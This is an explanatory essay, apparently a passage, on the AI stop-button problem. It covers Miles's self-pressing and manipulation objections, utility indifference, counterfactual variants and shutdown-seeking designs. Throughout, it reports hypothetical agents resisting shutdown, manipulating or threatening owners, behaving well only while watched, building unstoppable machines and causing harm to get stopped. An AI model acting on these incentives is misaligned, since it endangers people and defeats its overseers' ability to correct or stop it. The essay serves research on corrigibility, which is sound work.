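# Rewarding an AI for its stop button being pressed: the self-pressing and manipulation objections

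## What would an AI do if it were rewarded for being stopped?

In AI safety, the stop button problem (or shutdown problem) is how to build a capable AI that people can still switch off. An AI with a task has a reason to keep running, because it usually cannot finish the task once it is off. A designer might therefore reward the AI whenever its stop button is pressed. Miles (2017), in the Computerphile YouTube video *AI "stop button" problem* (3 March 2017), argued that this fix goes wrong in two ways. If the AI can reach the button, it will press it and skip the job (the self-pressing objection). Otherwise, it will manipulate people into pressing it (the manipulation objection).

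Both objections concern an agent that plans ahead, knows it has a stop button, and maximises expected utility. A utility function gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, gave a simple example in a podcast interview, Clearer Thinking's *AI Safety and Solutions* (2021). His function assigns 1 to any world with a cup of tea on the desk and 0 to any other. Because an agent can't be certain what its actions will lead to, it takes the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average of those numbers weighted by how likely it thinks each outcome is. Words like "wants" and "prefers" are shorthand for this ranking and don't assume the agent has feelings.

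"Nothing in the real world actually behaves this way," Miles said in the same interview. He defended the model as a simplification that much thinking about AI relies on, and said its problems matter more the closer a real system comes to it.

### The tea robot

The video makes its argument through a series of fixes, each of which fails. Summify's automatic summary, *AI "Stop Button" Problem*, and Mohan's written retelling about a cleaning robot, *The Stop Button Paradox*, give the main steps in the same order.

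A robot is sent to fetch a cup of tea, and a baby is in its path. The robot's utility function counts only tea, so it gives the baby no weight. When the owner runs over to press the stop button, the robot fights the owner off, because a stopped robot delivers no tea. Miles retold the story for Clearer Thinking with a vase in place of the baby, and compared the press to a move in the board game Go, as one more thing for the planner to reason about and work around. The robot doesn't need a survival instinct to resist. A coffee-fetching robot in Scientific American has the same incentive, since it can't fetch anything if it is switched off.

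Now the designer adds a reward for the button being pressed. If this reward is smaller than the reward for making tea, the robot still does better by making tea, so it still fights attempts to press the button. If the two rewards are equal, the robot presses the button itself as soon as it starts up, because that is an easier way to get the same reward.

The designer then moves the button to a place where only the owner can press it. The robot can now get it pressed only through the owner, so it has a reason to manipulate them. In Mohan's retelling, it deliberately does things that will force its creator to press the button. A robot that still prefers making tea to being stopped instead has a reason to be careful around the baby while the owner is watching. Summify compares this to Volkswagen, whose diesel cars ran cleaner during emissions tests than on the road. An owner who sees a robot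 behaving well cannot tell whether it would do the same unwatched.

The designer could also keep the button secret, but a general-purpose AI learns about human psychology, and sooner or later it would infer that people who build powerful machines give themselves a way to stop them. It would then have a reason to hide what it had worked out. Alternatively, the designer could patch each failure as it comes up, with one rule for babies and another for vases. But Miles told Clearer Thinking that a system which protects the 20 things its owner cares about most will still sacrifice the 21st whenever that helps it make the tea.

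### Equal rewards, unequal odds

Viewers found the equal reward hardest to accept, because if tea and a button press are worth the same, the robot should have no reason to care which it gets. In *How to solve the artificial intelligence "stop button" problem*, a readers' thread on the website Boing Boing, one commenter complained that Miles had assumed, without saying so, a second preference for whatever is quick and easy.

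The robot can prefer pressing its own button even when the press and the tea carry equal rewards. Suppose each is worth 10, failure is worth 0, and the robot succeeds at making tea nine times in ten. Trying to make tea then has an expected utility of 0.9 × 10 = 9. The button is on the robot's chest and a press is practically certain to work, so pressing it has an expected utility of about 10, and the robot shuts itself down. The commenter would have a point about a robot that was certain to succeed and indifferent to delay, since its two options would be tied, but any real chance of failing to make tea breaks the tie.

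Reducing the press reward to 5 reverses the incentive. The robot gets 5 if it is stopped but can expect 9 if it keeps working, so it will give up any amount of reward less than 4 to prevent the button from being pressed.

Both cases fit one line of algebra. Let R be the press reward and q the probability that someone or something presses the button before the robot gets going. The robot's expected utility is

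9 × (1 − q) + R × q = 9 + (R − 9) × q.

If R is above 9, the total grows with q, so the robot gains from anything that makes a press more likely. If R is below 9, it gains from anything that makes a press less likely. The robot is indifferent to whether the button is pressed only when R is exactly 9, and whether a designer can find that value and keep R there is a separate problem.

The same calculation applies when the robot cannot reach the button and must trick its owner into pressing it. Suppose the trick works 19 times in 20, and that when it fails the robot also loses the reward for making tea. The trick's expected reward is 0.95 × 10 = 9.5, which is still more than the 9 for honest work. If the robot can go back to making tea after a failed trick, even a trick that rarely works is worth trying.

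Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), made the point about odds before Miles did, in a May 2016 Stanford talk preserved as MIRI's *AI Alignment*. His example is a robot that scores 1 for a full cauldron while the button is off, and 1 for suspending itself safely once the button is on. Suspending is probably easier than filling the cauldron, so the robot would either press the button itself or ask, in Yudkowsky's words, "How can I troll the programmers into shutting me down?" Yudkowsky also noted that the robot would resist if suspension looked risky to it, so equal scores don't determine whether the robot will seek suspension or resist it.

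### The paper behind the video

Yudkowsky was drawing on *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015), which he had published the year before with three co-authors from MIRI and Oxford. The paper calls an agent corrigible if it tolerates or assists people's attempts to correct it or shut it down, and lists four minimum conditions. The agent must at least tolerate its programmers altering it or turning it off. It must not manipulate or deceive them. It should repair safety measures that break, or at least report the damage. And it must preserve the programmers' ability to correct it, even as it modifies itself or builds other agents.

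For the narrower case of a stop button they wrote U_N for the utility the agent gets from its ordinary job, and set five requirements for the complete utility function:

1. It gives the agent an incentive to shut down when someone presses the button.
2. It gives the agent no incentive to prevent a press.
3. It gives the agent no incentive to press the button itself, or to cause a press in any other way.
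4. It gives the agent an incentive to build subagents and successors only insofar as they obey shutdown commands too.
5. Otherwise, the agent maximises U_N.

Both of Miles's objections describe violations of the third requirement, and Soares and colleagues saw that the second kind could be much worse than the first. Programmers install a stop button to halt a system that is behaving badly, so bad behaviour is the most reliable way to get them to press it. Soares and colleagues warned that an agent with a large press reward and no access to the button might end up "executing intentionally harmful actions" to convince its programmers to stop it. A robot that switches itself off at start-up wastes its owner's money, but one that needs people to press the button may hurt someone because of a reward that was meant as a safety feature.

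Miles kept the 2015 paper's framing: a utility maximiser, its incentives to prevent or cause shutdown, and the button as a small model of a larger problem. Soares and colleagues had explicitly said they did not expect anyone to use their techniques to attach literal buttons to real machines. Miles replaced the algebra with an example involving a kitchen and a baby, and discussed the kinds of fixes a viewer would think of first. One of these, hiding the button, has no counterpart in the paper. He returned to the subject in August 2017 in Computerphile's *Stop Button Solution?*, which presents a proposed solution.

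### Why not forbid it?

The obvious reply is to make a rule that the robot loses points for pressing its own button, and more points for tricking anyone else into pressing it.

Soares and colleagues considered penalties of this kind and found them generally unsatisfactory. Their example is an agent that expects its programmers to change its goals and doesn't want them to. If the programmers penalise deception, the agent still benefits from their holding a false belief, so it has a reason to look for some exotic way of producing that belief that falls outside the definition of deception it was given. The tea robot presents the same problem. A penalty of 5 for pressing its own button reduces the value of pressing it from 10 to 5, below the 9 it expects from making tea, so the robot leaves the button alone. But leaning a broom where the cat will knock it onto the button may not count as pressing,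 in which case the robot can still expect nearly 10 from doing that.

Their second objection applies even if the penalties work. A programmer who relies on penalties is running a program that searches for ways to defeat its programmer, and is betting that the search will fail. In *Intro to caring about AI alignment as an EA cause*, Soares gave the rule of thumb that programmers should not run code that would try to resist shutdown, even if they are convinced it would fail. The 2015 paper compares the penalties to a refrigerating element added to a toaster because its heating coil burns the bread, a repair nobody would make.

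None of this proves that penalties are useless. The paper's wording is cautious, and a decent definition of the penalized behavior might well constrain an agent that is poor at finding loopholes. But the protection weakens as the agent gets better at finding them, so it is least reliable against the most capable agents, for which protection matters most.

If the definition is widened so that the penalty covers every act that makes a press more likely, the robot would be penalized for telling its owner "my arm is faulty and I may hit the baby", which is exactly what a corrigible robot ought to do. The rule would have to separate informing people from manipulating them, and it is not clear that anyone could write that distinction into a utility function. Soares and colleagues noted a version of this problem, that some acts which change the chance of a press are innocent.

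The Boing Boing commenter who disliked the equal reward had proposed instead that tea become worthless once the robot recognises an attempt to press the button. Another reader replied that the robot would then immediately try to press the button, which is right if a press still earns a reward. Even if a press earns nothing, the robot would lose the reward of 9 it was expecting whenever it recognised an attempt, so it would have a reason to stop people from trying or to avoid noticing when they do.

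### Which systems the argument covers

The agent has to know about the button and be able to affect whether anyone presses it. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) gives MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, as an example of a system that meets neither condition. People can turn MuZero off whatever its goal, because shutdown is not part of the world it plans in. Soares and colleagues agree that a working off switch is straightforward for ordinary software. Hiding the button is appealing because it would keep a capable agent in MuZero's position. This can work for a program that only has to model a game board, but it looks hopeless for a robot that has to understand kitchens and the people in them.

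The agent also has to prefer one outcome to the other. Thornley, a philosopher, proved that under some modest conditions, an agent that prefers a press will try to cause one, and an agent that prefers no press will try to prevent one. The conditions include that the agent's ranking of two options doesn't depend on what else is available, and that it predicts its own later choices. They don't require it to fully maximise expected utility, so Miles's remark that nothing real fits the model exactly weakens the argument less than it might seem. The result doesn't apply to an agent with no preference between a press and no press.

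The robot must also lose something it values when it is stopped, or it would have no reason to resist and the designer would have no reason to offer a press reward. Another reader in the Boing Boing thread denied that it loses anything, arguing that a robot that cares about its whole working life would accept a press because the owner will switch it on again later and will give no further orders to a robot that fights back. That is a fair point if the robot expects to wake up with the same goals. But people often stop a machine in order to change it, and a robot that cares about tea would count being replaced by a successor that doesn't as a loss. The robot would also accept being stopped only as long as the owner could punish resistance.

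In this argument, "reward" means what the agent actually pursues. Developers of learning systems also use the word for the score that shapes a system during training, and the two can differ. A developer who gives points for presses in training may get a system that values presses, or one with some other goal that happened to earn the same points. Miles's robot is an example of the first outcome, where training worked as intended.

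## Can the reward be balanced so that the AI does not care about the button?

The tea robot expects 9 from doing its job, so it neither gains nor loses from a press if the press reward is exactly 9. No designer will get the reward exactly right, but a small error may be harmless, because interfering with the button usually loses the robot some reward. It isn't making tea while it frightens its owner or barricades the button. Soares and colleagues worked out how much error these losses allow.

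### How far off the reward can be

The model has three steps. The agent acts, the programmers decide whether to press the button, and the agent acts again, knowing what they chose. If they pressed the button, the agent earns the press reward R by shutting down; otherwise, it earns its task utility, U_N.

Theorem 1 shows that if R is low enough, the agent will sacrifice some task utility to make a press less likely. Theorem 2 shows that if R is high enough, the agent will do the same to make a press more likely.

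Suppose the tea robot has a nervous owner, who will press the button with probability 0.5 if the robot simply gets on with its job. Frightening the owner raises the probability to 0.9, and blocking the button lowers it to 0.1. Either one costs 1 unit of task utility, so the tea is then worth 8 instead of 9. The robot's expected utilities are:

- getting on with the job: 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × R = 4.5 + 0.5R
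- frightening the owner: 0.1 × 8 + 0.9 × R = 0.8 + 0.9R
- blocking the button: 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × R = 7.2 + 0.1R

Frightening its owner beats honest work for the robot when R is above 9.25, and blocking the button beats honest work when R is below 6.75. Between those values, the robot leaves its owner and the button alone.

The proof of Theorem 1 gives a general formula for the lower limit, which is the task's value after blocking (8) minus a margin. The margin is the penalty for blocking (1) times the original chance of no press (0.5), divided by the amount by which blocking reduces the chance of a press (0.4). This equals 1.25, so the lower limit is 8 − 1.25 = 6.75 and the upper limit is 8 + 1.25 = 9.25.

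The designer can safely set the reward up to 2.25 too low but only up to 0.25 too high. The limits differ because the robot incurs the penalty for interfering only if it goes on to make the tea, which it does nine times in ten after blocking the button but one time in ten after frightening the owner. An agent that can make a press nearly certain therefore faces almost no expected penalty for causing one.

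The range also shrinks as the agent loses less by interfering. It runs from 8.775 to 9.025 when interfering loses the agent 0.1, and only 9 is left when interfering loses it nothing. Soares and colleagues mention this in a footnote, but it matters a good deal because a more capable agent can presumably frighten or obstruct people with less effort.

Holtman (2019), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, simulated the problem of an AI blocking its stop button, using an agent that runs a factory for 25 time steps. The agent responded correctly once people pressed the button, but whenever it had any power to lobby them, it used that power to delay the press.

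Even a perfectly chosen reward goes out of date, because the 9 is the robot's estimate of its prospects, and that estimate can change. If the robot finds a kettle already boiled and becomes certain of success, the job is worth 10, and with an interference cost of 0.1 it does better by blocking the button than by accepting a reward of 9. If it finds the kettle broken and its chances drop to one in two, the job is worth 5 and it would much rather the button were pressed. Soares and colleagues make the same point with an agent that wins the lottery and then has a great deal to lose from being off. The designer also has to choose the reward before the agent first runs, when nobody may know what its task will be worth to it.

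### Indifference by design

A reward that adjusts itself would avoid this, and the idea predates the 2015 paper. In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagined a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first hint that it had turned against humanity. An AI with ordinary goals would seize the detonator, or the person, before doing anything else. But if the AI valued being blown up exactly as much as succeeding, seizing the detonator would only add a step that could go wrong, so it would most likely defect while the person still held the detonator.

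Setting the two utilities equal by hand would require knowing how much the AI values defection, and anyone who knew that would remove the motive instead. Armstrong instead tied the explosives to a random event, such as a quantum measurement, that has a very high probability of setting them off. For each possible history up to the measurement, the designer compares the average utility of the worlds with each outcome, then adds a constant to the utilities in one group so that the averages match. This doesn't change how the AI ranks the worlds within a group, and nobody has to understand the utility function to do it.

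Soares and colleagues, with Armstrong as a co-author, applied the shift to the button press itself. Let U_S be a utility function that favours shutting down. The agent gets U_N if there is no press and U_S + f(a₁) if there is one, where a₁ is its first action and

f(a₁) = E[U_N | no press; a₁] − E[U_S | press; a₁].

The first term gives the agent the score it would have expected had nobody pressed the button. The second subtracts the score it expects from shutting down. An agent that sees the button pressed shuts down (Theorem 3), because its first action has already fixed f and it can raise its score only by doing what U_S rewards.

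In the kitchen example, suppose U_S gives 1 for a safe shutdown. If the robot gets on with its job, the correction is 9 − 1 = 8, so a press is worth 1 + 8 = 9, the same as no press. If it frightens the owner, the tea is worth 8, the correction falls to 7, and a press is worth 8. Blocking the button also leaves it with 8. The probabilities of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.1 no longer matter, since for each action the robot gets the same amount whether or not the button is pressed. It gets on with its job because 9 is more than 8.

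Theorem 4 generalises this. The agent always prefers the action with the higher E[U_N | no press; a₁], so it will not give up any of that quantity to make a press more or less likely. Because the correction is recalculated from the agent's own expectations, a boiled or broken kettle no longer upsets the balance.

### Managing the news

The quantity in Theorem 4 is an average over only the worlds in which nobody presses the button. An agent can raise this average by doing its job better, or by arranging for the button to be pressed in worlds where the job goes badly, which removes those worlds from the average.

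Soares and colleagues show this with a coin toss. The agent gets 10 if the coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so it expects 5 if it just watches. It can also build a small arm that presses its stop button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only if the coin lands heads, which raises the average over worlds without a press to 10, so the agent builds the arm.

The agent's arithmetic is correct. On heads it gets 10. On tails it shuts down, and the correction compensates it with what it would have expected without a press. That is also 10, because the arm presses the button on every tails, leaving only heads in the no-press worlds used to calculate the compensation. Theorem 5 describes the same behaviour. Before the agent observes the button, it acts exactly like one that cares only about U_N and believes nobody will press. Such an agent would treat a commitment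 to press on tails as a way of preventing tails.

The tea robot would do the same. A string that pressed the button whenever an attempt at tea failed would raise the robot's expected utility from 9 to 10, so it would give up anything less than one unit of task utility to set one up. If it couldn't reach the button, it could commit to smashing plates whenever the tea went wrong, so that the owner would run over and press the button. Soares and colleagues warn of an agent that commits in advance to destructive acts after any disappointing result.

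This brings back the manipulation objection from the Computerphile video in a narrower form. This agent benefits from a press only after bad luck, whereas an agent with too large a fixed reward benefits whatever happens. But almost any result can count as bad luck next to a better one, so the agent could take wild gambles and get itself stopped in all but the best outcomes.

The agent also has a reason to prevent presses that would follow good news. If an existing arm pressed the button when the coin landed heads, the agent would remove it. The agent would have the same incentive to change programmers who would press the button on seeing something that U_N rates very highly. The programmers included the button because they didn't fully trust U_N, so these may be the cases where they need it most.

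Soares and colleagues compare this to evidential decision theory, which ranks each action by how good the news of having taken it would be. The philosopher David Lewis criticised that theory in 1981 for recommending "an irrational policy of managing the news".

Arbital's reference article *Utility indifference* describes a version with no correction term. The AI gives a fixed weight of 75% to worlds where the button is not pressed and 25% to worlds where it is, and averages its utility within each group. When an asteroid is about to hit the Earth, the AI commits to pressing the button if and only if the asteroid strikes. The worlds that carry 75% of the weight then contain no strike. So the fault seems to come from averaging over worlds selected by whether the button is pressed, and a cleverer correction term would not remove it.

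### Machines that nobody can stop

Theorem 6 is about what the agent builds. Suppose an AI is writing software for heavy machinery on a construction site, and making the machines halt when someone presses the stop button would take slightly more work. The AI will skip that work, no matter how little effort this saves or how much harm the machines would do by continuing to run after a press.

Suppose that with stoppable machines the task is worth 8.99 and a press scores 1 under U_S, while with unstoppable machines the task is worth 9 and a press scores −1,000. With unstoppable machines, the correction is 9 + 1,000 = 1,009, so the total after a press is 9. With stoppable machines, the total is 8.99. The agent chooses the unstoppable machines to gain 0.01, because the correction offsets any loss in U_S from damaging its own shutdown.

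Soares and colleagues thought this would be harder to fix than the coin problem, since the refund is central to how the balancing works. It also exposes a conflict between two of their five requirements. An agent that behaves exactly like a U_N maximiser until the button is pressed won't give up any U_N to stay stoppable. Telling it to put staying stoppable above everything else doesn't work either, because it could then use up valuable resources repeatedly checking that it can still shut down. They report that Armstrong's own version, in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (2015), avoids this failure but still produces an agent that takes bad gambles.

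### Brittle, and indifferent to what people know

Theorem 4 covers interference that causes the agent some loss. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) examines cases where avoiding the button brings a small gain. In its games, a human supervises an AI whose reward function has a 10% chance of containing a sign error. Giving the AI a large reward for shutting down made it shut down even when its goals were correct, so it produced nothing of value.

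Carey then tried a simple form of indifference, in which the AI's reward for shutting down equals whatever reward it expects at the moment it reaches the button. When a detour around the button slightly reduced the AI's reward, the AI did not take it, and the human's expected utility was 0.9. When the detour slightly increased the reward, say because the AI could reuse the button's hardware for something else, a faulty AI took it. One time in twenty, the human lost 50 units of utility as a result, enough to make running the AI worse than not running it. Carey thought a small gain from the detour was just as realistic as a small loss.

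Recalculating the reward so that the AI is always exactly indifferent often leaves its best action undefined. Carey considered letting the human break ties. But an exactly indifferent AI faces a tie whenever it could shut down, so it would have to ask the human every time, and there would be little point in giving it any autonomy.

A design that removes an agent's direct incentive to resist a button press can still leave an indirect one (Holtman 2021, *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*). If the agent's goals lead it to consider threatening people, its threats will work better once it has blocked their access to the button.

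Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, add that a stop button is of little use to someone who doesn't know when to press it. In one of their examples, a person wants the AI to shut down half the time and, if not manipulated, asks for shutdown exactly when they want it. Manipulating the person earns the AI a little extra reward but may stop them from asking. An indifferent AI manipulates them and then obeys whatever instruction it gets, which leaves the person with an expected utility of −1/4, where 0 is neutral. Preventing a press is only a side effect of the manipulation, but indifference gives the AI no reason to avoid it.

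### Counterfactual versions

Soares and colleagues suggested that counterfactual reasoning might fix the coin problem, and left the details to later work. Their agent evaluates an action by how well things go in the worlds where nobody presses the button. A counterfactual agent would evaluate it by how well things would go if something outside the agent's control held the button up and left everything else as it was. The coin would then still land tails half the time, and the arm would push uselessly at the stuck button. Building the arm would therefore be worth 5, no more than watching.

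Taylor (2016), in *Two problems with causal counterfactual utility indifference*, turned this into a utility function using a hidden die. On one very rare roll, an invisible mechanism jams the button. On another, equally rare roll, it presses the button automatically. The AI's utility counts only these two cases, using U_N in the first and shutdown utility in the second. Pushing or guarding the button makes no difference in either case, so the AI has no reason to do so, and the arm is of no use to it. Carey and Everitt point out that this kind of agent also has a reason to keep its machines stoppable, because its plans now take into account worlds where the button is pressed.

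But Taylor's AI ignores nearly everything that is likely to happen. It acts as if whether the button gets pressed had nothing to do with whether people try to press it, and it will accept bad bets from anyone who knows that the two are connected. It also plans for worlds where people push the button and the button jams. People might then try to stop the AI with bombs, so it would prefer to manipulate them beforehand into not fighting back. In Carey and Everitt's example of the manipulated person, a counterfactual agent chooses the same policy as an ordinary indifferent one.

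Armstrong's original version also avoids the coin problem as long as the AI cannot influence the quantum measurement, because it then cannot make the measurement depend on the coin. But the AI again has a distorted view of the odds. It plans as though the detonator will fail, and would bet heavily on that.

*'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) sets out conditions for making a reward depend on an event without giving the agent a motive to cause it. In its example, a robot hands out over-18 wristbands at a concert and later earns rewards for serving drinks to people wearing them. This leads it to give everyone a wristband. One remedy is to count only the drinks served to the 1% of guests whose ID a human happens to check. The robot can't influence who those guests are, and it goes back to giving wristbands only to people it believes are adults.

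This remedy works only if the agent cannot affect the chance of the substitute event and the event is statistically independent of the reward it controls. The second condition rules out a device like the coin-pressing arm. A real stop button meets neither condition by default, since people press it in response to what the agent does. Another of Armstrong and O'Rourke's methods replaces the actual event with what would have happened under some default behaviour, but they note that this doesn't help if people are meant to have actual control. They also found that a compensating reward for changing goals is unstable, because an agent would neither gain nor lose by deleting the compensation.

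*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) describes a more recent scheme, related to indifference, in which the agent can refuse shutdown without penalty. Each action then earns what it would be worth if the agent refused, plus a small bonus if the agent chooses to accept. An arm that requests shutdown on tails gains nothing, because its value is calculated as if the agent refused, and the coin is still tails. The bonus depends only on being willing to accept, so the agent gets it whether or not a request arrives and has no reason to provoke one. The design requires an agent that pursues only its immediate reward, and it leaves part of Carey's problem unsolved. Hudson notes that the scheme doesn't strictly discourage blocking requests when blocking carries no penalty, so developers would have to ensure that tampering with the shutdown channel always carries at least a small one.

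## Could an AI that wants to be shut down be safe and useful?

Utility indifference is meant to make an AI not care whether its stop button is pressed. Other proposals let the AI want the button pressed but control what it must do to make that happen. If it can only do so through useful work or through an ability its developers would fear, a press either rewards useful work or shuts down a dangerous AI.

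### The sign of the reward

*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) studies AIXI, a theoretical agent that can learn any computable environment and chooses the actions with the highest expected total reward. No computer could run AIXI, but it is a standard model of a very capable agent. The paper defines death as receiving no more observations and taking no more actions. It proves that a reward-maximising agent treats dying exactly like entering a state where the reward is always 0.

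Adding the same constant to every reward normally leaves an agent's choices unchanged. Here it can reverse them, because the 0 for death does not move with the other rewards. Suppose an agent can end itself now or run for ten more steps:

- With rewards between 0 and 1, ten steps at 0.6 each are worth 6 and ending is worth 0, so it keeps running.
- With 1 subtracted from every reward, ten steps at −0.4 each are worth −4 and ending is still worth 0, so it ends itself.

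Martin and colleagues proved that an agent that knows how its environment works avoids any action that leads to certain death if its rewards are never negative. They also proved that such an agent takes a fatal action as soon as one is available if its rewards are always negative.

Learning systems have shown the same effect by accident. In *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) examined agents that earn reward for behaving like an expert. Under one common reward formula, rewards are mostly negative at the start of training, so agents often learned to end the episode early instead of imitating the expert. Under a formula that gives only positive rewards, an agent can instead go round in loops to keep collecting them.

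Martin and colleagues suggested that negative rewards could serve as a tripwire. An AI would destroy itself once it was competent enough to do so, before it could improve itself into something far more dangerous, and nobody would have to define a forbidden act and enforce the ban. They called the proposal tentative and wrote that an agent that seeks its own destruction is itself a safety risk, and that giving it a relatively safe way to destroy itself is a significant design challenge.

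They also found that an agent that has to learn about its environment becomes more and more confident that it will survive, because it never observes its own death. An agent that had tried and failed many times to end itself might stop expecting to succeed, which would weaken the tripwire.

The self-pressing objection applies fully to an AI that wants to be shut down. In *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents*, Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024) judged such an agent "fairly safe" but "not very useful".

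### A button in a safe

In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson (2024) propose building an AI whose only final goal is to be shut down. They would get work out of it by placing it in an environment where it could not shut down until it had either done enough work or developed a dangerous ability.

In their main example, developers worry that an AI will learn to hack. They lock its shutdown button in a safe that can be opened by cracking cryptographic codes, and offer the AI access in exchange for completing tasks. As long as the AI can't hack, completing tasks is its best way to reach the button. If it learns to hack, it opens the safe and shuts itself down instead of using the skill against people. For an AI that is supposed to stay offline, the developers could put the shutdown procedure on a website.

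The philosophers Goldstein and Robinson therefore accept that the AI will press its own button. If it does so before doing any work, the developers learn that their barriers were too weak, and the AI is already off.

Goldstein and Robinson also think shutdown is an easier goal to specify than human flourishing. Developers could define it as the AI's use of computing power falling below some threshold, and train the AI by rewarding it each time it presses a shutdown button. Shutdown also limits a problem Goldstein and Robinson call entrenchment. An AI told to make a thousand paperclips can never be completely sure it has succeeded, so it may go on counting them and making spares. An AI that has shut down can't do anything more, though they acknowledge that it could still take extreme precautions before shutting down.

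### The barrier creates the motive

An AI that can reach its stop button has no reason to manipulate anyone. Locking the button in a safe gives it a reason, because a person then decides when the AI has earned access, and the AI can manipulate that person instead of doing the task. The barriers that make a shutdown-seeking AI useful also create the motive that the manipulation objection describes.

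According to *A Stupid Idea for AI Alignment* (2026), a post on the blog Slime Mold Time Mold, the design requires that doing the task be easier for the AI than ending itself without permission, and that ending itself be easier than killing its owner. The first condition is harder to meet for harder tasks, which are presumably what developers want advanced AI to do. Making a cup of tea may well be less trouble than provoking the owner into shutting the AI down, but years of medical research almost certainly would not be.

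Goldstein and Robinson distinguish two versions of the objection. The AI might be unsafe because it harms people when it tries to manipulate them into switching it off, or useless because these attempts keep succeeding. They give three replies.

The first is to redesign the AI after a safe failure. Suppose an AI that should draw cute animals starts drawing disturbing pictures so that someone will turn it off. The developers turn it off and adjust the next version so that disturbing pictures earn less reward than cute ones. This is reasonable for bad pictures, but the failure is safe only because the AI chose a harmless provocation. An AI that managed a hospital's drug orders could get itself stopped with one dangerous order, and redesigning it afterwards would not help the patient.

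Their second reply is to propose a slow shutdown. If the AI misbehaves, people cut its computing power until it is barely running and can't manipulate anyone, but don't switch it off completely. Misbehaving is then a worse way for the AI to get shut down than doing its task.

This deters the AI only if it minds waiting enough. Suppose a prompt shutdown is worth 10 to the AI. Honest work leads to one with probability 0.9, and provoking the owner leads to one with probability 0.95, so the AI prefers provocation by 9.5 to 9. If provocation leads to a slow shutdown worth only 8, its expected value drops to 7.6 and the AI prefers honest work. But honest work takes time too. If the job is so long that a shutdown at the end of it is worth only 7, honest work is worth 6.3 and the AI prefers provocation again. The slow shutdown therefore has to take longer than the job. People might also abandon the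 policy when it mattered most, since few would leave a machine half running after it had done something terrible.

The third reply is to use these AIs only in development. Developers would build shutdown-seeking systems first, use them to check that their methods are safe, and then build AIs with ordinary goals for the public. The public AIs wouldn't try to get themselves stopped, but Goldstein and Robinson concede that they would also lack the tripwire. The public AIs would also have the original stop button problem.

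"Shutdown-Seeking AI" argues that the manipulation objection is decisive only if nobody can design effective barriers to manipulation, and that this is probably hard to show. The paper leaves the question open for superintelligent agents. This argument seems to put the burden of proof in the wrong place. Developers who want to deploy such an AI need evidence that their own barriers work, including against provocations they haven't thought of.

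### Harm as a way of being stopped

When Goldstein and Robinson posted a draft online in 2023, several readers thought they had underestimated the danger. One critic argued that for most tasks people would want a very capable AI to do, failing catastrophically would be a far easier way to get shut down than succeeding. The AI would have a reason to cause a lot of harm, because more harm makes a shutdown more likely. It might also carry out its threats, as long as it could still do worse if people left it running.

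A defender replied that any AI whose goals depend on what people do could threaten those people. People could also commit to shutting the AI down whenever it made a plausible threat. They would lose the AI's work, but they could build a better version next time.

The critic answered with the example of an AI that threatens to blow up a building unless someone gives it $100 for a staples factory. People would naturally respond by switching it off. That would be a loss for an AI that wants staples, so it has some reason not to make the threat. A shutdown-seeking AI would get what it wants from the same response. People would also be more willing to give in to it, because switching it off ends the danger, whereas the staples AI might take the money and remain dangerous.

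The critic seems to be right on this point. Other goals can lead to extortion too, but the usual defence is to shut the AI down, and only a shutdown-seeking AI would be demanding exactly that. Committing to stop the AI on demand would remove most of its reason to do real harm, but it would then ask to be stopped as soon as it started up. Such a policy prevents manipulation by in effect letting the AI press its own button, so the self-pressing objection applies again.

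### Other ways it could go wrong

Goldstein and Robinson concede several other risks, including that an AI trained to press a shutdown button may come to care about the button instead of the shutdown. It would then have a reason to disconnect the button so it could keep pressing it. As a possible remedy, they point to the negative rewards studied by Martin and colleagues, which tie the AI's goal to shutting down rather than to any particular device.

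The AI might also shut itself down in a destructive way. With access to a bomb, it might destroy itself along with a large part of the population. If it regarded its copies or similar systems as part of itself, it might try to destroy the whole world to make sure that no part of itself survived.

The answer depends largely on whether the AI wants to be shut down permanently or only once. An AI that wants never to run again has a reason to disable anyone who could restart it, as several readers of the draft pointed out. An AI that wants to be shut down only once has no such reason, but if it has another goal to pursue after restarting, it may set up defences so that nobody can disable it permanently while it is off. Goldstein and Robinson considered permanent shutdown the safer goal, arguing that an AI would do better to simply try to shut down than to try to overpower humanity first and risk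 being blocked. This argument is convincing if the AI would probably lose such a fight, but less so if it would probably win.

A shutdown-seeking AI may also resist people who try to give it a different goal, because losing its current goal would make it less likely to shut down. It would therefore not be corrigible in the sense of the 2015 paper. Goldstein and Robinson accept this, but argue that an AI that lets people stop it can be safe without being corrigible.

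They are more optimistic about any AIs that a shutdown-seeking AI builds. They argue that if it needed help with a task, it would face the same safety problems as human developers and would probably choose the same solution, making its helpers seek shutdown too. Critics replied that an AI that cares only about its own shutdown has no reason to mind what its creations do afterwards.

### Conitzer's two sandboxes

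In *Mr. Meeseeks as an AI capability tripwire*, a 2023 forum post, Eric Zhang proposed an AI that wants above all to shut down and only secondarily to do its task. It could shut itself down by solving a "tripwire problem" that was too hard for it in normal operation but easier than doing anything dangerous. One reader objected that the AI might refuse to work at all. If developers build such AIs only because they expect them to work for their release, an AI that would rather not exist has a reason to be the kind that never cooperates. Zhang's version partly avoids this problem because the AI also values the task for its own sake. Another reader objected that it would be wrong to create a mind that wishes not to exist.

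Conitzer (2026) develops a similar design in more detail in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*. The AI's primary goal is to be shut down, and if it fails at that, it pursues a useful task. It runs inside two sandboxes, which are barriers that limit what a program can reach. The inner one is deliberately weak, so that an AI with any worrying ability can break out of it. A simple, fast shutdown button sits just outside it, within an outer sandbox that is as strong as the developers can make it.

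Conitzer, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, gives an informal theorem stating when this would work. He describes each AI by a list of its capabilities and makes four assumptions:

1. For every dangerous set of capabilities, some strictly lower set is already enough to break out of the inner sandbox.
2. Before building a dangerous AI, people will build one that lies between those two levels, and will finish testing it before they try anything stronger.
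3. That AI will immediately break out and press the button.
4. People will then stop building stronger AIs.

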